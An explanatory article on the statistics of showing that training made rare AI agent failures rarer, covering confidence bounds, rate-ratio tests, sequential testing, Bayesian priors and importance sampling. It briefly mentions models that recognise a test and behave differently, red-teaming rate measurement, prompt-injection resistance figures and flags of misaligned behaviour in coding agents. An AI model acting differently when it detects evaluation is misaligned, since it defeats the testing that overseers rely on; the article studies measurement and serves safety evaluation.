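# Measuring whether training reduced failure rates far below one in a thousand

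## What it means to say that training made a rare failure rarer

Developers of AI agents often train a system to stop making a particular mistake, such as driving a car into a wall, letting a robot fall over or writing insecure code. When the mistake is severe but rare, it is hard to check whether the training worked. At a rate of one failure in ten thousand runs or lower, an ordinary test produces few failures or none, both before and after training. Measuring the change draws on statistics, reliability engineering and the testing of machine-learning systems.

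Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling (*Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, 2018). Each run began from a standing pose and counted as a failure if the head sank below 0.7 metres. They then tested five trained agents for five million runs each, far more than a developer would normally run. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 runs, and the five ranged from one fall in 60,000 to one in 180,000. Training had taken fewer than 300,000 runs. A developer who tested the median agent 10,000 times would have had about a nine in ten chance of seeing no falls.

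Suppose this developer retrains the humanoid to fall less often, repeats the test and again sees no falls. The two results are equally consistent with the humanoid now falling ten times less often, falling as often as before, or falling somewhat more often.

### Episodes, rates and normal use

An *episode* is one complete run of the agent, such as one attempt by the humanoid to stay on its feet, one drive or one conversation. The *natural distribution* is the mix of situations and chance events that the agent meets in normal use. The *failure rate* is the probability that an episode drawn from this distribution contains the failure. The most direct way to estimate it is *plain sampling*, also known as naive or vanilla Monte Carlo, which means running episodes from the natural distribution, counting the failures and dividing by the number of episodes.

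Situations and chance contribute differently to failures in different kinds of agent. For the humanoid, the situation is the starting pose, and chance is any later randomness in the agent and the simulator. A language model writes by drawing one fragment of text after another at random, so the same request can produce thousands of good answers and then a bad one. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, study the failure rate for a single fixed request, which they put to the model repeatedly. In practice, the natural distribution would include all the other ways programmers might ask for the same code.

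A comparison over time uses the *rate ratio*, which is the failure rate after training divided by the failure rate before it. A ratio of 1 means no change, 0.5 means the failure became half as common, and anything above 1 means it became more common.

The rate also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the agent, such as the unit. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, cite a ceiling of one failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft and one in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. Comparing the two figures requires converting hours and items into a common unit. Another choice is the judge, the person or program that decides what counts as a failure. Reichherzer and colleagues had a language model write functions that load a data file, and an automatic test tried each function on a malicious file. In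 two late versions of the model, every failure they counted came from code that used the safe loading command but did not catch the resulting error. This code failed the test without containing the security hole the test was meant to detect, so a fall in that count would have been weak evidence that the hole had become rarer.

In red-teaming, people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that the measured rate of such behaviour depends on the model, the method of provoking it, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling plan. Changing any of the last four changes the measured rate even if the model stays the same, so a before-and-after comparison has to hold those four fixed.

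The mix of test cases matters most, because developers tend to test on hard cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document released with the model, reports that resistance to attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Successful attacks therefore became about eighteen times rarer among the attacks that an automated attacker generated for the test. For several other evaluations, built from difficult conversations, OpenAI warns readers not to take the scores as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

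In some settings there is no fixed mix of situations to sample from. The weather does not react to a self-driving car, but people may, and some may try to make it fail. He and colleagues propose treating such variables as an adversary within reasonable limits and judging the system by the worst plausible case. That is a sensible safety standard, but the resulting number is no longer the failure rate in normal use.

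### Training on failures and testing for them

Developers also usually train agents by plain sampling, which gives the agents few rare failures to learn from. *CoachNet* (2021), a paper on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), explains that an improving agent spends more and more of its training on situations it already handles, while the rare hard ones hardly appear. Developers therefore often oversample, filling the training with situations in which the agent fails. Uesato and colleagues did this by hand for a simulated racing car, training it on tracks with sharper turns than those in the natural distribution, and report that its failure rate fell roughly twentyfold. They could measure this by plain sampling because the median agent still crashed often, about once in 1,000 episodes.

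After oversampling, failures in the training logs can't be used to estimate the natural failure rate, because the agent met an artificially hard mix of cases. The number of training runs isn't a reliable indicator either. When Uesato and colleagues examined 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at intervals during training, the failure rate rose and fell from one version to the next, and the last version was not a safe choice. Only a separate measurement on the natural distribution can show whether oversampling, or any other change to the training, reduced the failure rate.

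### What a count of failures supports

That measurement is subject to chance, so seeing no failures in 10,000 episodes does not mean the rate is zero. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), Eypasch and colleagues urged doctors in 1995 to report an upper limit on the risk of complications that no patient had yet suffered, and engineers do something similar for parts that have never failed.

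Such a limit is an *upper confidence bound*, usually set at 95% confidence. If many testers ran the same kind of test and computed their bounds in the same way, about 95% of those bounds would lie above the true rate. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular agent's failure rate lies below its bound. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) add in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the guarantee holds only if every assumption behind the calculation holds, including the assumption that nobody chose which results to present after seeing them. If a developer retrains an agent ten times, tests all ten versions and publishes the bound for the one with the fewest failures, the 95% figure no longer applies to that bound.

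Another misreading they list is to take a test that detects no difference as proof that there is none, when the test may simply have been too small. Kaur, who works at a security company, gives the example of a test of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public set of harmful requests. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 will get through it without a failure about 59% of the time, and a model that fails half as often will do so about 77% of the time, so a result with no failures does little to tell them apart.

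### Below a ceiling, lower than before, lower by a factor

A developer who says that a rare failure is under control may mean that the failure rate is now below a stated ceiling, that the rate fell, or that it fell by a stated factor. Certifying authorities usually want the first claim, which requires testing only the current agent. Showing that the rate fell requires evidence about both the old and new versions. Showing that it fell by a stated factor requires still more evidence, because the developer must establish the size of the change as well as its direction.

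Test results can support one of these claims without supporting another, as an invented example shows. A developer tests a humanoid robot on 50,000 episodes before retraining and on 50,000 fresh ones afterwards, all from the natural distribution. The customer requires fewer than one fall in 10,000 episodes. The table gives four possible outcomes, and "yes" means the counts support the claim at 95% confidence.

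| Falls before | Falls after | Rate now below the ceiling | Rate fell | Rate at least halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | no | no |
| 10 | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 40 | 15 | no | yes | no |
| 400 | 100 | no | yes | yes |

With no falls in either test, the developer can state that the humanoid now falls at most about six times in 100,000 episodes, which satisfies the customer. But the developer can't tell whether retraining made falls rarer. The true rate may have dropped a hundredfold, or it may have risen from one in ten million to one in a million.

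If falls drop from ten before training to one after, the rate is shown to be below the customer's ceiling, but only barely. Despite the tenfold drop in the count, the developer cannot claim even to have halved the rate, because counts this small are compatible with an after-to-before rate ratio of almost 0.6. A drop from 400 falls to 100 establishes a large improvement beyond reasonable doubt, but the humanoid still falls twenty times as often as the customer allows. Proving that the rate at least halved also proves that it fell, but there is no other logical link between the claims.

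Tests for rare failures often produce no failures at all. Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model whose weights anyone can download, giving it a short round of further training to write code that compares secret tokens safely. The model fails when it uses a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. In 2,000 runs each of the original and fine-tuned models, they would typically see no failures. With no failures, they could put an upper limit on each model's failure rate but could not tell whether fine-tuning had lowered it. Separating the two rates took a few hundred thousand runs in total, which showed that the fine-tuned model failed less often.

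The largest developers publish claims that failures fell by some factor. OpenAI reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits the improvement to changes ranging from the pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. The comparison between the two models therefore cannot isolate the effect of any single change to the training, and it covers flags on the work of OpenAI's own staff. Six days after publishing the document, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

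### Finding a failure and knowing how often it happens

Many testing programmes look for a failure by whatever means finds one fastest and stop when they have it, without estimating a rate. This is *failure search*, which Uesato and colleagues distinguish from risk estimation. Their search method needed a median of only 33 episodes to make a humanoid fall. The method picked out the poses from which a fall was most likely, so one in 33 is not the humanoid's failure rate. The 33-episode figure depends on how good the search is as well as on how weak the agent is.

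*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) uses a terrain warning system on an airliner to show that finding a fault does not establish how often it causes a failure. Testing finds a combination of altitude, descent rate and nearby ground that makes the alarm sound too late. The certifying authority still has to know how often aircraft in the fleet meet that combination before it can compare the system with the maximum allowed failure rate. The same problem arises after a repair, because the repaired system has its own failure rate, and failing to find another fault does not establish what that rate is.

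Confirming that the agent now handles the cases it used to fail on doesn't help much either. Uesato and colleagues tried this with their humanoids, replaying the starting poses that had led to falls during training. One agent had learned to handle all of those poses but still fell from others, so its failure rate in normal use was above zero.

Searching for failures is still useful to a developer who wants something to fix, and the failures found can be used in further training. To make a claim about rates, the developer needs either very many episodes from the natural distribution or a method that deliberately provokes failures and then corrects the estimated rate to account for this.

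Simulators supply the most controlled evidence of both kinds, because researchers can run millions of episodes and check a shortcut against the true rate. He and colleagues warn, though, that a simulator that departs from reality may understate the risk. Experiments on language models allow similar checks, but a model may recognise a test and behave differently. The remaining evidence comes from deployment, in the mileage of vehicles on public roads and the logged work of AI systems in use. These records come from the natural distribution, but researchers cannot rerun the same situations with a newer agent.

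## How many episodes plain testing needs

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of episodes in normal use, and a developer tests it on n independent episodes from the same distribution. The probability that all of them pass is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is almost exactly e^(−np), where np is the expected number of failures. The statistical problem is the same for an agent that fails once in a thousand episodes and one that fails once in a million if np is the same, so it is easiest to work out the size of a test in expected failures, then divide by p to get the number of episodes.

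### A test with no failures

After a clean test, the 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which a test of that length would have no failures 5% of the time. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np = ln 20, or about 3.0, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Ten thousand clean episodes put the rate below 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean episodes, and showing that it is below one in 100,000 takes 300,000. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

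An agent that just meets the ceiling will rarely pass such a test. One whose true failure rate is a third of the ceiling will finish without a failure 37% of the time, and one at a tenth of the ceiling will do so 74% of the time. For a 95% chance of passing, the agent's true failure rate must be nearly sixty times lower than the ceiling.

The median humanoid described earlier fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester needs about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall. After 300,000, the chance of having seen none is 6.5%. Uesato and colleagues wrongly state in an appendix to their paper that after 2/p episodes the chance of having seen no failure is more than 50%. The formula printed just before that statement gives e^(−2), or 13.5%. The chance falls to 50% after about 0.7/p episodes.

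The same paper assigns a failure rate of 1 in 160,000 to two saved versions of the humanoid that never fell in 160,000 episodes, and calls the choice conservative. It is conservative compared with zero, but the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is three times as high, at about 1 in 53,000.

### Measuring a rate

When a test does produce failures, the developer can bound the rate from both sides with the exact binomial interval, which many textbooks name after Clopper and Pearson, who published it in 1934. Suppose k of the n episodes failed. The upper limit U is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability 2.5%, and the lower limit L is the rate at which k or more would:

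Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) U^i (1 − U)^(n − i) = 0.025

Σ (i = k to n) C(n, i) L^i (1 − L)^(n − i) = 0.025

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i episodes out of n. If k is zero, L is zero. The interval from L to U contains the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests, and usually somewhat more, because failures come in whole numbers and the limits are conservative. A common shortcut, the measured rate plus or minus two standard errors, is unreliable for rare failures, and with no failures it gives an interval of zero width.

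For rates below one in a thousand, the limits depend almost entirely on k. The table gives them as expected numbers of failures, and dividing by n turns them into rates. The last column gives one-sided 95% upper limits, which suit a developer who only wants a ceiling. Its first entry is the rule of three.

| Failures seen | 95% interval, both sides | 95% upper bound alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 3.0 |
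| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 17.0 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 118 |

One failure in 100,000 episodes is therefore compatible with any rate from about one in 4 million to one in 18,000.

The narrowing from row to row follows from how the failure count varies. With n episodes and a failure rate of p, the count has a mean of np and a standard deviation of about √(np), so the relative error of the estimated rate is about 1/√(np). Reducing that error to 10% takes 100 failures, or ten million episodes at a rate of one in 100,000. Reducing it to 1% would take a billion episodes.

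To get reference values for their humanoids, Uesato and colleagues ran 20 million episodes and report that two standard errors were at most 20% of the rate. This is consistent with the formula, which gives about 15% for an agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes. They also found that plain sampling needed 510,000 episodes, enough to expect between four and five falls, to estimate the rate within a factor of three 95% of the time. An order-of-magnitude estimate therefore needs about one-twentieth as many episodes as one with a 10% error, but it is too coarse to show that a failure became half as common. Even in a simulator, the larger numbers of episodes take a lot of computation. A separate measurement, with 160,000 episodes for each of 50 saved versions, used 231 days of processor time.

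### Testing whether one rare rate is lower than another

To claim an improvement, the developer has to compare two uncertain failure rates, p₀ for the old agent and p₁ for the new one. Let r = p₁/p₀ be the rate ratio, and suppose each agent runs n episodes. Because failures are rare and independent, the failure counts closely follow Poisson distributions with means np₀ and np₁.

Now fix the total number of failures, t, and ask how many of them came from the new agent. Each failure belongs to the new agent with probability np₁/(np₀ + np₁), independently of the others. The n cancels, leaving

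θ = r/(1 + r)

and the new agent's share of the t failures follows a binomial distribution with t trials and probability θ. If training changed nothing, r is 1 and θ is one half, and each failure is equally likely to belong to either agent, like the toss of a fair coin. The test asks how often t tosses would give the new agent as few failures as it had, or fewer. If that happens less than 5% of the time, the developer can say that the rate fell. When the two tests differ in size, with n₀ episodes before and n₁ after, θ becomes n₁r/(n₀ + n₁r), and the rest of the method stays the same.

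If the tests before and after training are the same size and training changed nothing, the probability that five failures all occur in the first test is 1/32, or 3.1%. For four failures, the probability is 6.25%. The developer therefore needs at least five failures in total to show an improvement at the 5% level, however many episodes the tests include.

If training cuts an agent's failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, a developer who tests each version for 100,000 episodes expects ten failures before training and one after, but the actual counts vary by chance. For the test to succeed, the old version must have at least five failures if the new one has none, seven if it has one, nine if it has two, and ten if it has three. Adding up the probabilities of all the successful combinations gives a *power* of 84%, which is the chance that the test detects the improvement. The developer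 would therefore miss a tenfold reduction about one time in six, even after 200,000 episodes.

Smaller improvements take many more episodes to detect. Detecting a fall from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000 with about 80% power takes roughly 390,000 episodes per agent, or 780,000 in total, because the developer has to distinguish about 39 expected failures from about 20. If both rates are a hundred times lower, the test needs a hundred times as many episodes.

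The same binomial distribution bounds the size of the reduction. Suppose the old agent failed ten times and the new one never did, in tests of equal size. The largest θ compatible with this result solves (1 − θ)^10 = 0.05, which gives θ = 0.259 and r = 0.259/0.741 = 0.35. The developer can claim that training reduced the failure rate by a factor of at least about 2.9, but not that it eliminated the failure, because by the rule of three the new agent's rate could still be as high as 3/n.

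If a test finds x failures before training and an equally long test finds none after, the rate ratio is below 20^(1/x) − 1. Showing a tenfold reduction this way takes 32 failures before training. A longer second test reduces the number needed. Ten failures in 100,000 episodes before training and none in 400,000 after would establish an elevenfold reduction, but an agent that had improved only tenfold would have less than a 2% chance of getting through the second test without a failure.

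The same shortage of failures makes it hard to choose among many versions. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 saved versions of the humanoid by plain sampling, and 36 of them finished the evaluation without a fall, so the counts gave no basis for choosing among those 36.

### What stopping early does

These figures all assume that the developer chose n before starting. In practice, people look at the results as they arrive and stop when the difference looks convincing. Suppose two agents with identical failure rates run side by side, and the developer applies the coin test after every failure. The chance that the test wrongly reports an improvement at some point during the first 20 failures is 9.9%, about twice the nominal 5%. A single test after the twentieth failure would wrongly report an improvement only 2.1% of the time. If the developer keeps running and testing indefinitely, the test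 is certain to report a false improvement eventually.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, demonstrated the problem in simulated comparisons of robot policies, the learned rules that choose a robot's actions. They ran Barnard's test, a standard fixed-size test for comparing two success rates, repeatedly as data arrived, and its false positive rate exceeded the limit. Their remedy, STEP, requires the tester to set a maximum number of trials in advance. It divides the permitted 5% error evenly over the steps up to that maximum and calculates which pairs of success counts justify stopping at each step. The calculation guards against the worst case among all pairs of equally good policies.

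Most comparisons in the STEP paper involve policies that succeed fairly often, but one is close to the rare-event problem, with success as the rare event. On a simulated cube-stacking task, one policy succeeded in 3% of 500 trials and the other never did. At a 1% error level, STEP could stop after 225 trials per policy, while two older sequential methods needed 329 and 417. At a 3% success rate, 225 trials contain about seven successes, and seven against none is the smallest result that satisfies the coin test at 1%, so STEP stopped about as early as is statistically possible.

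Other sequential tests need no maximum number of trials. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, keep a score that starts at 1 and multiply it by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀) after each pair of trials, where r₁ and r₀ are the results of the new and old policies on a scale from 0 to 1. ξ is also between 0 and 1, and may depend on earlier results but not on the current pair. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the average multiplier is at most 1, which implies that the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check after every pair and stop as soon as the score reaches 20.

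To apply this to rare failures, a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. When both agents pass, the multiplier is 1, so the pair adds no evidence. With ξ held at 0.5, each pair in which only the old agent fails multiplies the score by 1.5. Eight such pairs, with none in which only the new agent fails, bring it to 25.6. The fixed-size test needed five failures, so being able to stop at any time requires three more. At one failure in 100,000 episodes, that is roughly 300,000 additional episodes for each agent.

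The 2026 paper reports savings of up to 70% against fixed-size tests, on datasets with more than 4,500 runs on physical robots and 2,000 simulated ones. Some of the saving comes from graded scores, which give partial credit for an unfinished task and distinguish two policies faster than pass-or-fail scores. A developer could also grade near misses, such as by how low a humanoid's head sank. But the test would then compare average scores, and an agent can improve its average while falling more often in a few unusual poses. Graded scores support a claim about the failure rate only if the developer has separate evidence that better scores go with fewer failures.

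Repeated retraining and testing also makes a false pass more likely. Suppose a developer requires 3/c clean episodes to show that the failure rate is below a ceiling c, and retrains the agent and restarts the count after any failure. If the true rate is exactly at the ceiling after each of ten rounds of training, each test has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The developer can fix this by halving the allowed error at each attempt, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. This increases the number of clean episodes needed only modestly, to 3.7/c, 4.4/c and 5.1/c for the first three tests.

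### Rates that testing alone cannot show

None of these methods reduces the number of failures needed below a handful, and for some systems even a handful would take too long to observe. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. A single copy would take more than a million years, on average, to fail once, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years. They calculate that testers need three failures to distinguish a system that meets the requirement from one that fails ten times as often, with error rates of 5% and about 1%. Observing three failures would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

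Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also reject extrapolating from the history of repairs, which developers of AI agents may find tempting. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of a program's failure probability, which fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Even if that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Extrapolating from a failure rate plotted over the course of training is even less justified, since the humanoids' rate rose and fell between saved versions.

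The other is to multiply probabilities. Three separately written programs that vote on each output, each wrong once in a million inputs, would jointly fail about three times in a trillion if their errors were independent. But to confirm independence, testers would have to measure how often two programs fail together, which is as rare as the system failure they wanted to avoid measuring. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and joint errors were far more common than independence predicts. A developer who multiplies an agent's failure rate by its monitor's miss rate also assumes independence.

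The argument is weaker when testers can quickly produce the situations that matter. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers would need 16 days to show that a system meets the one-in-a-billion requirement if it receives one input a month and they can check each input in a tenth of a second. If it receives one input an hour, they would need 32 years. The argument therefore applies most strongly to systems that act continuously in real time, and the best-known example is the mileage needed to test a self-driving car. Testing is easier for a language model that answers separate requests. Three million conversations without a failure would put its failure rate below one in a million, provided that the tester can judge them all correctly.

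Safety engineers have always disagreed about quantifying software reliability. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that quantification works in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that one part of IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, while another part concedes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

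### What earlier evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics to reach much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli. In this approach, an observer starts with a distribution of belief about the failure rate, the *prior*, and updates it as results come in. They show that for an observer with practically no prior knowledge, the chance of surviving another m hours after n hours without failure is n/(n + m). The same formula holds for a long run of episodes. After 10,000 clean episodes, the chance that the next 10,000 are also clean is 50%, and for the next 100,000 it is 9%.

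Prior evidence can raise these figures. In the simplest family of priors that Littlewood and Strigini use, the prior counts as b failure-free hours already seen, and the chance becomes (b + n)/(b + n + m). In their example, the goal is an even chance of surviving a million hours (m) after only 1,000 hours of testing (n). This requires b to be 999,000, so 99.9% of the confidence comes from the prior.

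A developer's good track record provides little support for such a prior. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in n projects out of n, an observer who started with no opinion should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give a probability of about 92%, far too low to support a claim of a one-in-a-billion failure rate. They judge that combining such a record with a long failure-free test helps only modestly.

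Most experts also can't honestly specify a whole prior distribution. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the view that engineers can rarely be certain of a safety claim and that expert judgement will keep a role in supporting one. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, the approach associated with this work, requires only a partial belief, such as being 99% sure that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000. The analyst then uses the prior that gives the worst answer among all those that fit the belief.

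Before any testing, the worst prior puts the remaining 1% of belief on an agent that always fails, so the chance of failure in the next episode is about 1%. Ten thousand clean episodes rule that agent out. The worst prior now puts the 1% on an agent that fails about once in 9,000 episodes, which could have passed the test, and the chance of failure in the next episode drops to about 1.04 in 100,000. An observer with no prior knowledge would put it at about one in 10,000 after the same test. The expert's belief lowers the estimate roughly tenfold, but a sceptic who does not share that belief has no reason to accept the lower figure.

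The method can also shorten a test. Suppose the developer wants to be 95% sure that the rate is at most c, and an expert is already sure, with probability q, that it is at most a smaller value d. In the worst case, the number of clean episodes needed is

n = ln(19(1 − q)/q) / (c − d)

With c at one in 10,000 and d at one in 100,000, an expert who is 70% sure needs about 23,000 test episodes, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. An expert who is 90% sure needs about 8,300. An expert who is 50% sure needs about 33,000, more than under the rule of three, because the worst-case prior then assigns 50% probability to an agent that just misses the target.

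The expert's prior belief has to be about a failure rate clearly lower than the claimed rate, c. If the expert is 70% sure that the rate is at most c, and believes nothing more specific, the worst-case prior puts 70% of the belief exactly at c and 30% just above it. Clean episodes can't distinguish two nearly equal rates, so the confidence stays at 70% however long the test runs.

The prior belief also has to rest on something other than the test results, or the developer counts the same evidence twice. The calculation also assumes independent episodes from the natural distribution, a judge that misses no failures, and a prior about the version under test. The last condition is hard to meet after retraining, because the obvious source of a prior is the previous version's record, which carries over only if training introduced no new failures. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair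 can make a program worse by any amount, and that only a long run without failures gives confidence that it has not made it worse. They cite data from large software systems where, after many repairs, the next fix was as likely to reduce reliability as to raise it. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour far outside the situations the developer meant to fix, so the old version's record is weaker evidence about a retrained agent than about a patched program.

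## Sampling failures on purpose and correcting for it

A tester can produce failures much faster than plain sampling does by controlling the situations, for instance by putting fog in half of a self-driving car's simulated drives. The share of failing drives is then far higher than the failure rate in normal use, but the tester knows how much more often each situation came up than it normally would, and can correct for the difference.

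### Importance sampling

Let f(x) be the probability of an episode x under the natural distribution, and let I(x) be 1 if the agent fails in that episode and 0 if it does not. The failure rate p is the sum of f(x)I(x) over all possible episodes. In *importance sampling*, the tester draws n episodes from a different distribution g(x), the *proposal*, in which failures are common. Each failure then counts as its *importance weight*, w(x) = f(x)/g(x), instead of as 1. If the proposal makes an episode 500 times more likely, a failure in that episode counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimated rate is the average

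p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ)

The expected value of a single term, summed over all episodes x that the proposal can produce, is

Σ g(x) · [f(x)/g(x)] · I(x) = Σ f(x) I(x) = p

Because g(x) cancels, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the test it averages out at the true rate. This holds for any proposal that gives some probability to every failure that can occur in normal use (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*). But a tester usually runs the test once, and a single estimate can be far from the true rate.

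How far depends on the proposal. The ideal one is g*(x) = f(x)I(x)/p, which produces only failures, each in proportion to how often it occurs in normal use. Every weight then equals p, and one episode gives the exact rate. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing p and which episodes fail, but it shows what to aim for. Failures should be common, and the mix of failures should resemble the mix in normal use. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, derive a formula with one term for each aim:

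(relative error)² = [(1 − r) + χ²] / (rn)

Here r is the probability that an episode drawn from the proposal fails, and χ² measures how unevenly the weights are spread among the failures. It is zero if all failures have the same weight.

Suppose fog makes up 0.001 of normal driving, and the car crashes in one foggy drive out of ten and never otherwise. Its failure rate is one in 10,000. The tester's proposal picks fog half the time and ordinary conditions the other half, with the ordinary conditions in their natural proportions. A foggy drive then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and r is 0.05. In 1,000 episodes the tester expects 50 crashes, which give an estimate of 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 10,000. All the crashes have the same weight, so the relative error is √(0.95/50), about 14%. Plain sampling would need roughly 530,000 episodes to reach the same relative error.

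Picking fog every time would reduce the error only to 9.5%, because chance still decides which foggy drives end in a crash. To reduce it further, the tester has to steer the chance events during the drive, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. The weight of an episode is then a product of ratios, one for each step. Corso and colleagues point out that the simulator's transitions appear in both f and g and cancel, so the tester needs to know only the probabilities of the events being steered. The less those events influence what happens next, the larger the variance of the estimate.

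### Improving the proposal round by round

In the fog example, the tester knew where the crashes were. Without that knowledge, testers can use *adaptive importance sampling*, which improves the proposal from earlier samples. (They have also built proposals from the failures of weaker agents, from altered copies of a language model and from earlier versions of the same agent.) The best-known adaptive technique is the *cross-entropy method*. It requires a family of proposals with adjustable settings and a graded score of how close each episode came to failing. Corso and colleagues describe a version that works as follows:

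1. Run a batch of episodes from the current proposal and record each one's score and importance weight.
2. Rank the episodes by score and count the closest tenth, say, as failures. If this provisional threshold is stricter than real failure, use the real one instead.
3. Refit the proposal to the episodes that counted as failures, giving each one its importance weight.
4. Return to step 1 with the new proposal, and stop when the provisional threshold has reached the real one.

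Step 3 refits the proposal g to bring it as close to the ideal proposal g* as the family allows. The measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* D, the average of ln[g*(x)/g(x)] over failures as they occur in normal use. D is zero when the two distributions match.

Consider a simulated drone that meets one gust of wind per flight. Gusts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the drone crashes if the gust exceeds 4.75, which happens once in a million flights. The score is how close the drone came to the ground, and stronger gusts bring it closer. Each proposal is a normal distribution with the same spread and a different mean. With large batches, the rounds go like this:

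| Round | Mean gust in the proposal | Gust that counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 3.04 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 4.75 |

The fourth round produces a final proposal with a mean gust of 4.95, under which 58% of flights end in a crash. Sampling 1,000 new flights from this proposal estimates the one-in-a-million rate with a relative error of about 7%. Plain sampling would need about 185 million flights for the same precision.

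The method works unusually well in this example because all the crashes lie in one direction and a shifted normal distribution fits them well. If gusts from behind were equally dangerous, this proposal would essentially never produce one strong enough to cause a crash, and the tester would report half the true rate. Corso and colleagues therefore use several proposals to cover different types of failure. They weight each episode by its natural probability divided by its average probability under all the proposals, which lowers the variance of the estimate.

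### Splitting

*Splitting*, also called subset simulation, needs a graded score but no family of proposals. It defines a series of ever more severe stages, E₁, E₂ and so on up to real failure, where an episode that reaches one stage has also passed through all the earlier ones. The failure rate is then

p = P(E₁) × P(E₂ given E₁) × … × P(failure given the last stage before it)

If the chance of reaching each stage from the one before is one in ten, the chance of reaching the sixth is one in a million. For the drone, the stages are gusts above 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75.

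The tester first flies 1,000 times under the natural distribution and keeps the 100 flights that came closest to the ground. The 100th-closest distance becomes the first threshold. The tester then needs 1,000 new flights from the natural distribution, restricted to those that come at least that close. One way to get them, called Markov chain Monte Carlo, is to make small random changes to the gusts of the kept flights, reject any change that makes a flight miss the threshold, and accept the others at a rate that keeps the natural proportions. If the simulator can save its state, the tester can instead restart each kept flight from the moment it crossed the threshold, with new random events from there. The closest tenth of the new flights sets the second threshold, and the process repeats. At the last stage, the tester counts the share of flights that crashed.

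If the flights within a stage were independent, each stage would add 9/n to the squared relative error, where n is the number of flights per stage. Six stages of 1,000 flights would then give an error of about 23%. An error of 10% would take 5,400 flights per stage, or about 32,000 in total, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. The true error of splitting is larger, because many flights in a stage descend from the same few survivors. For an event with a probability of one in 100,000, *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) allocates 20,000 samples per stage, or 100,000 in total. Plain sampling would need ten million for a 10% error.

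When a failure is ten times rarer, splitting needs one more stage, while plain sampling needs ten times as many episodes. Splitting also uses no importance weights, so no single episode can dominate the estimate by having an enormous weight. But it can miss a whole type of failure. If a flight that would end in a crash looks safe at the first stage, the tester will probably discard it.

### Why both methods need a graded score

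Suppose the drone crashes on one flight in a million, and the simulator reports only whether it crashed. In the first round of the cross-entropy method, a batch of 1,000 flights has about a one in 1,000 chance of containing a crash. Without a crash, the method has nothing to refit the proposal to, so it draws the next batch from the same distribution. Splitting has no intermediate stages to use between an ordinary flight and a crash, so it has to estimate the one-in-a-million probability in a single step, which is the same as plain sampling.

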